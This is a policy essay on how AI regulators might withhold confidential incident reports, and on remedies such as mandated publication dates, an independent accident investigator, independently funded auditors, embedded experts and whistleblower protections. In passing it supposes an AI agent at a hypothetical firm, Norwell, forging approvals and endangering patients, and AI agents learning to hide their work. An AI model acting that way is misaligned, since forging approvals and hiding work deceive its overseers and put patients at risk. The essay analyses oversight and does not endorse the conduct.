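When a company reports a problem confidentially, the regulator can keep it secret too. Suppose Norwell reports that its agent forges approvals, and an official files the report and forgets it. Norwell has obeyed the law, but the hospitals still don't know about the forgeries. If the agent later harms a patient, the official has a new reason to hide the report, because it shows that the regulator was warned.

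### Publication dates set by law

A legislature can decide in advance what an agency must publish and when. Congress did so in 1989 for bank regulators' enforcement orders and in 2010 for the names of the Federal Reserve's borrowers. Such laws take away officials' discretion to delay, which addresses the temptation Bouvard and colleagues described, to stay quiet a little longer each time.

California has also set deadlines for reports on AI incidents. The Office of Emergency Services' first report on critical safety incidents is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a public list of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The list has a column for the filing date, so anyone will be able to see whether the office is late. Illinois's first report is due two years later and must include any changes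 to the law that the agency recommends.

What a regulator must publish matters as much as when. A bank regulator has to publish the order itself, which already exists and names the bank. The California office has to write a new report without names, and it decides which details would endanger a trade secret or public safety. This gives an official who wants to reveal little much more room to do so. The first report may even leave out the year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, because the office decided that it fell below the reporting threshold.

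An agency may also face few consequences for missing a deadline. CISA is more than a year late with its rule on reporting cyberattacks. Bank regulators can avoid publishing an order by settling the matter privately. A legislature could make it harder for a regulator to stay silent by making disclosure the default. Norwell's own report, minus any dangerous details, would then become public after 90 days unless the regulator published a reason for withholding it.

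### A separate accident investigator

The FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so if it investigated a crash, it would partly be investigating itself. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes instead. Congress created the board in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and separated it from the department through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. Congress reasoned that the board would sometimes have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and could do so properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from them.

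The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence. It lets the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA help establish the facts, because they know the equipment best, but it writes and publishes the conclusions itself. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board can be blunt about causes without deciding who should pay. When it sends the Department of Transportation a recommendation, the department has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons if it refuses. Both the recommendation and the reply are public.

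However, the board can't make anyone follow its advice. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer handle the problem through voluntary notices to airlines instead of ordering a fix. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

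The board also tends to investigate only after harm has occurred. It reported that FAA managers had discouraged reports near Reagan National Airport, which an agency rarely publishes about itself, but it did so after 67 people had died. An AI investigator with the same habits would have ignored Norwell's bad night because nobody was hurt, so it would need the power to investigate near misses.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is perhaps the closest AI equivalent so far, but OpenAI set the investigation's limits. A public board with subpoena power could have examined OpenAI's safeguards whether or not the company agreed. It could also have asked what state officials knew and when.

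### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can look for problems before anything goes wrong. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published safety documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

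The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. The regulator can't withhold the findings, because customers can read them too. But state officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so a company that redacts too much keeps information from them as well as from the public.

The audit also covers only the section of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor therefore has to check incident reporting only as far as the company's own framework deals with it, so a company that promises little in its framework can pass easily.

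California took the audit requirement out of SB 53 in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, lists other AI bills that lost their audit requirements, including one on health care and one on companion chatbots. The analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit and by what standards. Trade groups had complained that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent".

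Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 are meant to supply those rules. The first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The second, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones starting in 2029. Neither law requires any company to have an audit. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the audited company, but not to the state.

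In November, Newsom's advisers recommended making independent testing compulsory. If the trade groups' real objection was the lack of qualified auditors, that objection should weaken once the state has a register of them.

Congress has a stricter plan in the draft Great American AI Act, which the committee's analysis also describes:

| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act (draft) |
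|---|---|---|---|
| Must large developers have audits? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer, from among licensed auditors |
| Who gets the findings? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The company | A federal AI centre, which publishes combined summaries |

In every column, the company chooses its auditor. Illinois and California forbid tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. If Norwell pays $1 million a year and usually keeps its auditors for ten years, a harsh first report could cost the auditor $9 million in future fees, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

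The auditor's staff may also be thinking about their next job. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit.

Legislators did remove a worse incentive from SB 813. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) shows that the bill originally protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. That would have given companies a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

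There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which some auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

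Random assignment would be harder for AI companies, because judging their safeguards is harder than measuring smoke and few organisations are yet qualified to do it. A central fund would be easier to set up. Anthropic has itself proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Experts inside the company

An annual audit can miss what happens between visits. In October 2026, a bipartisan committee of Australia's parliament recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). An expert at OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare intrusion in August, when the company's security team recorded it, four weeks before OpenAI emailed the government.

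OpenAI has already agreed to let a team from Apollo Research work inside the company, but by invitation. Experts placed by a government wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. Australia would need some leverage to place them, because the leading developers are foreign. The committee suggested one form of leverage for a related purpose. Companies could train models in Australia only if Australian security agencies got early access to them.

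The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Even so, the owner and resident inspectors of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed a deep hole that leaking acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel. Workers found it in 2002.

The commission's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later concluded that officials had let the plant delay shutting down for an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. The commission's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, having people on site did not stop the regulator from putting the company's finances first.

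If an embedded expert reports only to the government, the government can likewise withhold the findings. Australia's government has not released its own review of the Medicare breach, so better information from inside OpenAI would not necessarily have reached the public. The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI. If the experts reported to that inquiry as well, ministers would find it harder to withhold a bad finding.

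### Telling legislators and other governments

Legislators can question officials in public, but they won't know to ask about a confidential report that nobody has mentioned. At an August hearing, California legislators got the emergency office to explain its view of the Hugging Face break-in, and an Australian senator's request for emails revealed that officials had missed OpenAI's message for a day and a half. Both incidents were already in the news.

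Requiring a regulator to notify others automatically keeps it from withholding what it knows. A congressional proposal would make the Commerce Department report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours, while California lets officials decide whether to pass on what they learn.

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, is stricter about the summaries companies send on risks from their internal models. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and they aren't on the list of documents that officials may pass on. If a summary showed that a company's AI agents had learned to hide their work, a careful official might doubt whether they could tell the federal government. Illinois has similar limits, but each incident report there goes to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General, so neither can hide a report alone.

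Sharing information with another country can also help, since foreign officials have less reason to protect an American agency's reputation. But Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to do this without requiring it, and the recipient must also keep the information confidential. Each extra copy raises the risk of a leak, which may make companies less frank. Sharing is most useful when the other government can act on a warning privately, for example by checking its own computer systems.

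### Whistleblowers

An employee can still speak up if every official channel fails. California's experts had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties, and early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members as well as staff. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025 narrowed the special protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

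Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that AI companies had a legitimate concern about trade secrets. But outside contractors often do safety work and may be the first to see a failed test. A confidentiality rule could protect trade secrets while still letting contractors qualify.

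The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a more favourable account of the final law than the newspaper does. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a missing incident report or a misleading safety statement, because California's general whistleblower law already covers reports of lawbreaking. If the company has broken no law, only employees who meet the narrow definition can report a danger, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk.

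The law protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that a specific and substantial danger exists, even if no harm has occurred yet. The Public Press wrote that it generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, which seems too strict a reading. But employees do have to judge whether a single incident could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in property losses. An engineer at Norwell who feared that the agent would poison patients one at a time, in different hospitals, might not be protected.

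New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but workers there may be better protected because the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to even one person.

A company that retaliates against an employee in California faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, which is probably the stronger deterrent. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass what it receives to their directors every quarter.

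These rules mostly help information reach officials, and they do less once officials have it. In California, SB 53 protects employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't list journalists. If the Attorney General did nothing, an employee could still go to a federal authority, but going to a newspaper would be much riskier. A regulator's own staff are best placed to expose its silence, but SB 53 doesn't cover them, so they have to rely on separate laws for government employees.

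### Acting for show

Officials who expect public scrutiny may start acting to impress the public. After Congress made bank regulators publish their orders, the orders grew longer and filled up with boilerplate. An AI agency under similar pressure could pad its yearly report with general remarks about risk, or fine a famous company over a late form while a harder case waits. Officials may also stop writing down their doubts, which would leave less of a record to examine later.

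Publicity made the bank regulators wordier, but it also made them act sooner. A legislature can keep more of that benefit by asking for facts that are hard to pad. For each incident, an agency could publish the dates when a report arrived, when someone first acted on it and when the people at risk got a warning. Readers will notice if the warning date is missing. Those dates alone would have exposed the delay in Australia.

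Such a table could still encourage hasty action, because an official can end the recorded delay by sending a pointless letter. An outside investigator who reads a sample of the files could distinguish such letters from useful action.

### Matching the tool to the motive

The right tool depends on why officials are staying quiet:

| Reason for silence | More likely to help | Less likely to help |
|---|---|---|
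| Fear of blame | A separate investigator, or automatic notice to legislators | A report the agency writes about itself |
| Pressure from the industry | Publication dates and contents set by law | Auditors whom the companies choose |
| Fear of losing companies' cooperation | A legal right of access for auditors or resident experts | Access by invitation |
| Fear that publication will do harm | Delayed publication, or confidential sharing with other governments | Immediate publication of everything |
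| Too few staff | Fees from developers, or outside auditors | A deadline with no money behind it |

From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its law, which should make understaffing a weaker excuse. Whistleblower protection could help with any of these motives, because only one person has to disagree with the decision to stay silent. But that person must know about the problem, and the law must protect them if they report it to someone other than the official who is ignoring it.
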